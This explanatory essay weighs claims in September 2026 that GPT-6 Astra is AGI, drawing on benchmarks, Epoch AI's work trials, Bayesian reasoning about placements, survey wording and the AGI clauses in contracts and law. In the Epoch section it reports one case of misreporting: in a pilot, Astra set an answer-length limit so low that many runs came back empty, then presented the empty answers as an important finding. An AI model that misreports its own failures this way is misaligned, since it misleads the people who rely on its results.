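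More evidence could settle the dispute about how o3 solved the puzzles. OpenAI could explain how the o3 preview worked, or testers could give it unfamiliar problems in which it can't check an answer before committing to it. Pfister and Jud proposed a new benchmark with a much wider variety of unknown tasks for a similar reason. ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, was a later step in that direction.

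## Worked case: the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. By the end of that weekend, the company's president and the head of its preferred chip supplier had both said that AGI was here. Neither named a definition or a test, so anyone checking the claim must first work out which ones to use.

### What the two men claimed, and Marcus's reply

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to another report of the briefing quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said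 the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Brockman was even less specific about which model he meant. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said it might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor, but that "somewhere in there" OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about what people will think, so a survey would test it better than a benchmark.

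Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when he described a system that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considered it a detail whether the memory is part of the model or consists of notes the model writes to itself. Someone who thinks AGI requires the model itself to keep learning could accept everything he said about Astra's abilities and still not call it AGI.

Only days before, two of his colleagues had given different answers, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title asks why people still won't call such a strong model AGI. Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI was not quite at AGI, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way to AGI. Chen's figure is a personal estimate, not an AGI Score,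 so it shouldn't be compared with GPT-5's 57%.

On September 6, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X. The rest of his post was about how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra (The Next Web, 2026). He was replying to a post in which the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang had made a similar claim in March, when his criterion was an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). That criterion at least sets a definite threshold, though one successful company would be weak evidence of generality.

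Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him saying that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions" and that the post was an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus was right that Huang gave no definition, and Brockman didn't give one either. Huang's interest in selling chips is a good reason to want evidence for his claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

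Unless the claim comes with a definition of AGI, its truth depends on the definition each reader uses. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas repeats his view that AGI came with the first large language models, which would mean that AGI did not first arrive in September. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading. By that standard, Astra is not AGI.

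Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, had been using Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself. His remark doesn't imply that Astra is a human-level system, because it may still fail at a lot of what he can do.

### Which tests has Astra taken?

On September 10, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal for AGI researchers, published a comparison of Astra's results with tests for AGI that researchers had proposed over the decades. The society collected these tests because neither Brockman nor Huang had named one.

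The oldest is the Turing test, which Alan Turing called the imitation game. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. More practical proposals include the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. The Robot Student Test, also practical, requires it to get through university, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do ordinary paid jobs. The society also lists newer benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and measures of how long a system can work alone.

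| Evidence about Astra | Tests |
|---|---|
| Results from Astra itself | ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6%), OSWorld 2.0 (72.6%), Agents' Last Exam (59.3%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%), Humanity's Last Exam with tools (57.2%), AutomationBench (41.4%) |
| Results from earlier GPT models | Imitation game, Lovelace Test |
| No direct evaluation | Other proposed dimensions of general intelligence |

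Astra hasn't been directly evaluated on some of the proposed tests, most obviously the physical ones. It has no body, so it can't attempt the coffee test unless somebody connects it to a robot. Whether that counts against it depends on the definition of AGI. DeepMind's levels and the AGI Score both leave out physical skills, while the charter definition arguably includes them because it covers most economically valuable work.

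Results from earlier models are weaker evidence about Astra than they look. Astra could very likely hold a convincing conversation, since its predecessors could, but it might do worse in the imitation game if its developer trained it to be more open about being an AI. Lovelace Test results transfer even less well, because whether designers can explain an output depends on what they know about that particular system.

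Another weakness of Astra's own results is that no score on any of these benchmarks means AGI. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing how a system handles something new, and Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it, depending on the test setup. But ARC Prize said after the test that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to an article from the Australian Computer Society. In the same article, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says the benchmark's games measure fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI.

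### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

AGI Society's list includes one test with a clear pass mark, the Marcus and Brundage test, which requires success on eight of ten tasks. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote it for a bet about AI at the end of 2027, and Marcus mentioned it in his reply to Huang.

Seven of the tasks are hard but fairly familiar work. They include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, and converting written proofs into a form a computer can check. The other three call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

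A system that did everything except the three prize-level tasks perfectly would score seven and fail, so it has to succeed on at least one of them to pass. Forrester objects that several of the requirements look more like superintelligence than AGI, and the pass mark supports this objection because hardly any educated adult could reach it. With a pass mark of seven, the list would be a much more ordinary test of breadth.

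Forrester also complains that Marcus helped develop the definition behind the AGI Score and then moved the debate to the ten tasks. The two standards differ a lot, because the AGI Score compares a model with a well-educated adult and leaves out specialist know-how, which the ten tasks require. It is reasonable for Marcus to use both, but his demand for a definition would be more convincing if he said which standard Astra had to meet.

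Some of Astra's results bear on the ten tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 games resemble the video-game task, although they are much simpler than commercial games. Astra has also converted at least one important proof into a form a computer can check. These results are encouraging for Brundage's side of the bet, but they cover too few of the tasks to reach eight.

### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

That proof was OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The stronger internal model found it, and Astra only formalized it by writing out every step in a language that a computer can verify. OpenAI published the proof within days of the AGI claims, so readers that week could easily have credited Astra with all of it.

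Astra deserves credit for formalizing a long proof, which is difficult. But a system can formalize a proof that it could never have found, so the discovery is evidence of the internal model's abilities, not Astra's.

The proof matters more if the claim is about the company. "Astra is AGI" is about one model, but "OpenAI has reached AGI", which Axios says Brockman believes, could cover anything OpenAI has, including the internal model that produced the proof. The claim about the company therefore has better evidence, but it is harder to check because outsiders can't test the internal model themselves.

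### "Jagged AGI" that can't yet do the job

Two verdicts on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026 seem to conflict. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called the model "almost" AGI. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met its standard for employees on a single task from its own work.

Unlike Brockman and Huang, Mollick states a definition, under which an AI counts as AGI if it equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes the physical world, dealings with other people, and most jobs, since computer work is only one part of them.

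He then gave Fable 5.2 a series of hard projects. From a single prompt, it turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, working out the controls from the code of two existing apps and writing six games. When he asked for a business that would make $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the trial before the business launched, so the trial shows only that the model can plan a business.

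A third project shows why Mollick said "almost". He asked Fable 5.2 for an engaging version of a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first attempt was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. After more feedback, it produced a website about 35 major works, and he thinks the site would have taken people months to make. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but Mollick had to find them all himself.

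Epoch's test gave models no such feedback. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt at each task, with its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get.

GPT-6 Astra took part in that round and tied for first place with Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. Both met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that 65% is still a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work, and somebody has to find the mistakes before fixing them. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported the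 empty answers as an important finding about the models.

In November, Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 17 points more for Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard in analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

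| Part of the placement | Mollick | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thing rated | Fable 5.2, with his feedback on some projects | Six models, including Fable 5.2, working alone |
| Tasks | Ambitious projects that he chose | Epoch's own regular work |
| Comparison group | Most human experts | Epoch's employees |
| Pass mark | His judgement of the result | Every item expected of an employee |
| Aggregation rule | Overall impression | Each task separately, plus an average |
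| Verdict | "Almost" AGI | No task passed |

Differences in the pass mark and in how much human help was allowed explain most of the disagreement. Under Epoch's rules, the Auden course would have failed, because Mollick would have had to judge the joyless first version. Under Mollick's rules, an Epoch editor could have told Astra about the empty answers and perhaps received a sound experiment an hour later. The two verdicts also agree more than their headlines do. Mollick wrote that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and Epoch's results are good examples.

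Epoch's headline also needs a caveat, because the researchers had removed a basic chart-making task from the test. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always make the models look as though they can do almost none. The sample is also small and comes from one demanding employer, so it can't show how the models would do at most computer work. But for an employer who wants to hand over a task completely, Epoch's test is more useful than Mollick's trials, because it shows what happens when nobody corrects the model.

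### What the models can do

Mollick's label also doesn't show how much the models have improved. He applied it to Fable 5.2 nineteen months after applying it to o3, although he found that the newer model's weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

Astra can use ordinary software through the screen, without a special connection to each program. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability, OpenAI reports that it completed 72.6% of the work at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city and draft a tax return from a wage statement. It also helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

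Mollick (2026) writes in *The Overhang* that, with guidance, Astra and Fable 5.1 can reliably do work that would take a person weeks. His examples include a playable 3D version of Zork, a text-only game from 1977, for which Astra had to decide what every place and monster looked like. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 has since solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

Astra's abilities are also uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that, at launch, Astra set a record on the mathematics part of Epoch's index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. In Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that the best models could hardly beat six months earlier, Astra wins 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but 17% at the hardest,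 where top human players win about 85%.

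## How much one placement should change a forecast

People who read that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, or that Claude Fable 5.2 almost is, often want to know something more practical, such as whether an AI system could keep a small firm's accounts for a month without help. A model's placement is evidence about that question. A forecaster can raise or lower a probability to fit the strength of that evidence, whereas a judge applying a contract has to accept or reject the placement.

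### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, even if the evidence sounds impressive. The odds convert back to a probability when divided by one plus the odds.

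In this invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system can do the accounts unaided, then learns how raters have labelled it.

| Evidence | Probability if it can do the job | Probability if it can't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label that nearly every chatbot gets | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| A strict label that raters rarely give in error | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 60% |
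| The strict label, then an independent one as strong | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 (for the added label) | 90% |
| The strict label, then another based on the same benchmarks | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 (for the added label) | 64% |

The common label hardly changes the forecast, even if it is accurate, because a system that couldn't do the accounts would probably have it too. OpenAI's stage one is a label of this kind. A common label is more informative when it is missing. If the new system didn't have it, the ratio would be 0.05/0.10, and the forecast would fall from 20% to 11%.

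How much the strict label should change the forecast depends heavily on the 0.05 chance that raters give the label to a system that can't do the job. If that chance were 0.02, the label would raise the forecast to 79%, but at 0.15 the forecast would reach only 33%. Raters seldom publish this number, but a forecaster can roughly estimate it by checking how many earlier systems with the same label later failed at similar work.

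### What makes a placement weaker

The last two rows of the table differ because placements can depend on each other. Suppose the first rater gave the strict label by mistake because the system had seen the test questions during training. A second rater who uses the same questions will probably make the same mistake. In the example, 75% of incapable systems that have one label also get the other, so the extra label should change the forecast very little.

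Real placements often overlap like this. The survey that called GPT-4 "Embryonic AGI" cited Microsoft's "Sparks" paper, so a forecaster who counts both is partly counting the same trials twice. Overlap can also be hard to see. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that about four in ten reuse older material, so two tests with different names may share questions.

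Broad levels are weak evidence even when every rater works independently. For example, DeepMind's Emerging level could include both a system that keeps simple accounts well and one that ruins them.

Selective publication also lowers the ratio. Suppose a company tries five independent tests, each with the strict label's error rates, and announces any success without mentioning the failures. A capable system would get at least one label 83% of the time, and an incapable one 23% of the time. The ratio drops from 6 to about 3.7, and the forecast rises to 48% instead of 60%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites research showing that companies' selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard.

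A rater's financial interest matters for a similar reason. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a criterion is less independent when its author profits from the verdict, though that doesn't make it false. The forecaster should ask how likely the rater would be to announce the label if the system couldn't do the job. An admission against interest also deserves extra weight. Sam Altman had strong reasons to praise GPT-5 at its launch, so his statement that it couldn't keep learning was better evidence than his statement that it was generally intelligent.

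### Does the test measure the right thing?

Even an honest rater with fresh questions can overrate a system if the test doesn't measure what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores are evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. For example, the GSM8K benchmark is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and it uses school word problems and counts only answers that match exactly. A high score is direct evidence that a system can solve such problems, but it is evidence about reasoning only if the problems require it.

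Small design choices can break that link. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose writers keep the arithmetic simple because calculators are banned. A good score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers. Kearns notes that paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can shift a model's results drastically.

Tests made for people need particular care when used on AI. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists took decades to work out which tests cover human intelligence, and that AI may need different tests, just as children and adults do. Burnell and colleagues list construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in their proposed tests of human-like faculties.

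Benchmark designers often don't examine this uncertainty. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts read papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. Most papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

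These figures are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The 53.4% is also generous, since it includes papers whose authors only argued that their design captured users' needs better. A benchmark that lacks evidence may still be good, but nobody knows how often an incapable system would pass it, and a forecaster needs that number for the likelihood ratio.

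Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, examined benchmarks that are meant to represent paid professional work or long tasks with tools. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. Zhu used 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had results on all 12 benchmarks, four of which were these "economic" ones. Zhu fixed the main hypotheses and thresholds before starting, then ran two tests:

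- **Structure:** After adjusting for release dates, do the four economic benchmarks form a group of their own, with scores that rise and fall together separately from the rest? Under the rule set in advance, they did not.
- **Prediction:** If one economic benchmark is hidden, how well do the other 11 predict its scores? A single average explained 77% of the variation. A richer summary with three underlying factors explained 81%.

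The three-factor summary's advantage was small, and it reversed under a different family of statistical methods. The summary also predicted most of the other benchmarks better, so its advantage wasn't specific to economic work. A high score on a "professional work" benchmark is therefore not wholly new evidence to someone who already knows a model's general results. Zhu acknowledges that predicting one benchmark from others doesn't show that any of them predicts real professional work.

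The best remedy is to test the system on the job itself. Burnell and colleagues consider it "absolutely critical" to evaluate a system on the important workflows it will be used for, whatever its cognitive profile. In the accounting example, the firm would learn more from a trial month checked by an accountant than from any general level. Epoch AI's trials on its own regular work are evidence of this kind.

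### Why order is better evidence than level

Raters agree more about which model is better than about how good any model is. This is partly because moving a pass mark can change the models' levels without changing which one scores higher. If one model scores 80 and another 60, a pass mark of 50 passes both, 70 passes only the first, and 90 passes neither. Similarly, the stricter average that Fourati proposed lowered the scores of both GPT-4 and GPT-5 but kept GPT-5 ahead.

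Different benchmarks also tend to rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as coding and mathematics.

One explanation is that the scores largely reflect a single common factor that makes a model do better or worse on everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu found that one factor accounts for 74.5% of the variation that the 12 benchmarks have in common.

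Zhu also cites an example from a price index built on benchmark scores. Some of the benchmarks were flagged for contamination, which means that models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

A forecaster can use a ranking of models by comparing a new model with one whose abilities are known. If an older model keeps accounts reliably, and a new model scores higher on nearly every test, the new one can probably do the job too. The forecaster doesn't need to know whether either model is Competent, Emerging or 57% of the way to AGI.

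Ten benchmarks that rank one model above another aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because they mostly measure the same ability. Extra benchmarks make it less likely that the higher-ranked model was just lucky, but they can't show whether that ability is the one accounting requires.

Much of the agreement also comes from progress over time. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half the variation in the common factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to be sure of the size of the drop. Kearns found that the common factor in an older set of models appeared to be a stand-in for model size. It is therefore much harder to rank two models released in the same month than to agree that GPT-5 is better than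 GPT-4.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that AI models differ from the people in a psychological study because developers build each model to improve on the last, train many of them on overlapping text, and tune them for known benchmarks, all of which makes scores rise together. Krakauer found that one component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialize in reasoning. The later group contained just four models, so the fall is a reason to check for specialization but doesn't prove it.

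Specialization can reverse the order of two models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that one capability number predicts most scores well, but that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed the main dimension of benchmark scores and found a second pattern of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, common in Anthropic's Claude models. When two models rank close together overall, their ranking is therefore poor evidence of which will do better at a particular job. For example, Fable 5.2 clearly led GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work despite their close overall ranking.

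### How wording moves forecasts

A model's placement can be strong evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another that sounds similar. AGI forecasts are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact question, and rewording the question can change a forecast more than a year of news does.

The clearest example comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

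The 69-year gap between the task and occupation forecasts is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both questions also included instructions to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when asked about jobs, or considered adoption despite the instructions.

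The forecast date for the task question had moved 13 years earlier since the previous survey, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The difference between the dates for "tasks" and "occupations" was about five times as large. The answer format also affected the forecast. People who gave the probability of the task milestone by fixed years implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while people who gave a year for each fixed probability implied a 50% chance within 17.

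AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* finds that the task result, which gives the earlier date, has been far more widely reported than the occupation result, and combines the two into one estimate. A combined date is harder to quote selectively, but it hides how much the forecast depends on which question was asked.

More specific questions are useful because events can prove the forecasters wrong. The same researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years later. An event could settle a forecast about "AGI" this clearly only if the question defined the term.

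Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI in much more detail. The system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of its panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

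The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree this century. If it does, experts expect that to happen in 2050, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expect it in 2047. These dates have a different meaning from the similar date of 2047 in the earlier survey because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Including that chance would push the experts' 50% date to somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

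The panel rule gives the question a clear resolution, but it also means people are forecasting the panel's opinion. A cautious panel might withhold the label for years after a system met the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised an earlier report on this panel after critics pointed out that it treated predictions of what panelists would say as ordinary probabilities.

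Public forecasting sites use very different rules. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of July 2032 in August 2025. The play-money site Manifold copies its criteria in its own version of the question. Both require a single software system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and may send images and audio. The system must also assemble a model car, answer questions accurately and write working programs. Assembling the car requires robotics, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out, but the system doesn't have to beat top professionals in every office job.

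A market on the betting site Polymarket has no capability test. According to the rule listed by Struct, it pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that the company has created AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI* lists a market with a similar rule and shows a 44% chance of an announcement before 2030. The institute's expert figures imply only about a 20% chance of panel agreement by 2039. Someone could reasonably hold both views, because a company can announce AGI long before its systems outperform professionals in every office job.

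Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" has a different likelihood ratio for each of these questions. It is very strong evidence for the announcement market, where traders might argue over whether it already counts as an announcement. It is weak evidence that Astra can assemble a model car, and not much better evidence that it can outperform professionals in every office job.

### The best case for levels

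Levels are still useful because they summarize a lot of evidence. Few people have time to study dozens of benchmarks, and an honestly assigned level can give them a reasonable starting point. But a forecaster who has already studied all the results behind a level learns almost nothing more from it, unless the rater also had private evidence, such as access to an unreleased model.

A single rating that summarizes many results works best when readers can convert it back into expected results on specific tests. The Epoch AI index combines many benchmarks into one number, and an accompanying chart shows what a model with that number should score on each benchmark, so a forecaster can check the expected score on a familiar test. The index also lets forecasters compare models over periods long enough for any single benchmark to saturate. A scheme with named levels could offer something similar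 if it included typical successes and failures for each level.

Levels are also convenient for tracking change. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. When the institute asked again nine months later, the average among people who answered both times had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

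This scale ranks expected impact, not ability, and its levels are so broad that two people might disagree about whether electricity belongs at level 8. An average of 8.06 therefore means little by itself. But the institute asked the same people the same question, so the rise is good evidence that their expectations changed.

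## When a rule or contract depends on a placement

A forecaster who relies on a wrong placement can correct the forecast the next day. But if a law or contract ties a duty or payment to that placement, someone may already have paid, and getting the money back may take a lawsuit.

Rating a system too high usually hurts different people than rating it too low. Suppose a law requires extra safety testing for any system that reaches a certain level. Testing costs the developer €2 million. An untested system that has reached the level does €20 million of damage to other people on average, which testing would prevent. If p is the probability that the system has reached the level, testing prevents €20 million × p of expected damage, so it is worth its cost whenever p is above 10%. But the developer bears none of the damage and would pay the €2 million whatever p is, so it has a reason to argue for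 a definition that few systems meet.

Whoever writes the definition can therefore shift money and risk from one group to another even if the AI systems stay the same. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the same company, OpenAI, could gain from announcing AGI when it raises money and from denying it when an announcement would bring regulation or contractual costs.

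### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Public reports indicate that, under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI would make the initial decision, which it had a stake in. In October 2025, the companies announced that Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offering its models to developers through the Azure cloud service, until AGI. OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration.

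A premature declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights too soon, and a late one would have tied OpenAI to one partner for too long. The panel reduced the conflict of interest, but it still needed a definition of AGI. Experts who favoured the AGI Score could have honestly disagreed about the same model with those who favoured OpenAI's charter. The agreement was also private, so the public could neither read it in full nor appeal.

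On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder reported that the clause was gone, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, also treated it as having ended. The companies didn't say whether the clause had proved unworkable. The new terms are easier to apply because fixed dates don't require an expert panel's judgement.

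Greg Brockman could therefore announce "the AGI era" four months later without triggering any of the contract's terms. The new terms had removed one motive for declaring AGI too early, but they had apparently also removed the outside check on such a declaration.

### Can a definition settle a dispute?

OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate when the arrangement stopped suiting them. A government that copies somebody else's threshold into its laws usually has no say when the owner revises it. J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher at a Mexican university, wrote *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* with such governments in mind. The paper, from June 2026, proposes five criteria for whether a definition of AGI can settle a public dispute:

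- **Testability:** competent people could run a test and agree on the result.
- **Breadth:** the definition requires a wide range of abilities, and a claimant can't choose convenient tasks afterwards.
- **Autonomy:** the definition makes clear whether a system has to act autonomously. Either answer is acceptable.
- **Comparison:** the definition fixes the comparison group or other standard precisely enough to test.
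- **Stability:** the rule keeps its meaning over time, and a record shows any changes.

Each criterion gets a rating of low, partial or high. The paper doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the reasons for disagreement. A separate, unscored audit then records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it.

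Aguilera Briones applied the framework to the claim that current systems (those covered by sources from 2024 and 2025) are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Basis of the definition | Example scored | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | A composite written for the paper | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
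| Economic value | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Levels of capability | Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Psychological tests | AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning efficiency | ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

A sixth position rejects any single shared definition, so it yields no verdict. The only definition that supports the claim also gives the lowest ratings. Aguilera Briones explains that the claim uses the "well-educated adult" from the psychological definition but omits the requirement to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, counting only the tasks on which the systems outperform the adult.

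This is a good diagnosis of a common argument, but the comparison was somewhat unequal. Aguilera Briones wrote the claim and also assembled the performance definition from common phrases, and no organization had proposed it in that form. A real performance test can be much stricter. The Marcus and Brundage test, for example, fixes its tasks and pass mark in advance, so it would probably rate higher for testability and stability.

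Some of the evidence is also old. The "no" for learning efficiency relies on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Newer models have since done far better on ARC Prize's games, so a new assessment would need another reason to refuse the label, such as the foundation's view that a high score doesn't prove AGI.

One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and nobody else has repeated the exercise. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and discloses that wider use of the framework would benefit the author's own research programme. A second scorer could easily rate some entries differently. For example, the AGI Score gets "High" for testability, but Hendrycks and colleagues let assessors choose the best tests available at the time, and under the framework's own rules a definition that leaves an important data requirement open rates only "Partial". The framework's questions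 are therefore more useful than its ratings, at least until other people have tried it.

### The EU's computing threshold

The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training, rather than a general level, to decide which models get its strictest duties for general-purpose AI. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer must test it for misuse, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

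A developer can estimate a count of operations before training begins, without a comparison group, a list of tasks or a published placement. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies never release. OpenAI's internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had no public rating on any level scheme, but OpenAI must know roughly how much computing went into it.

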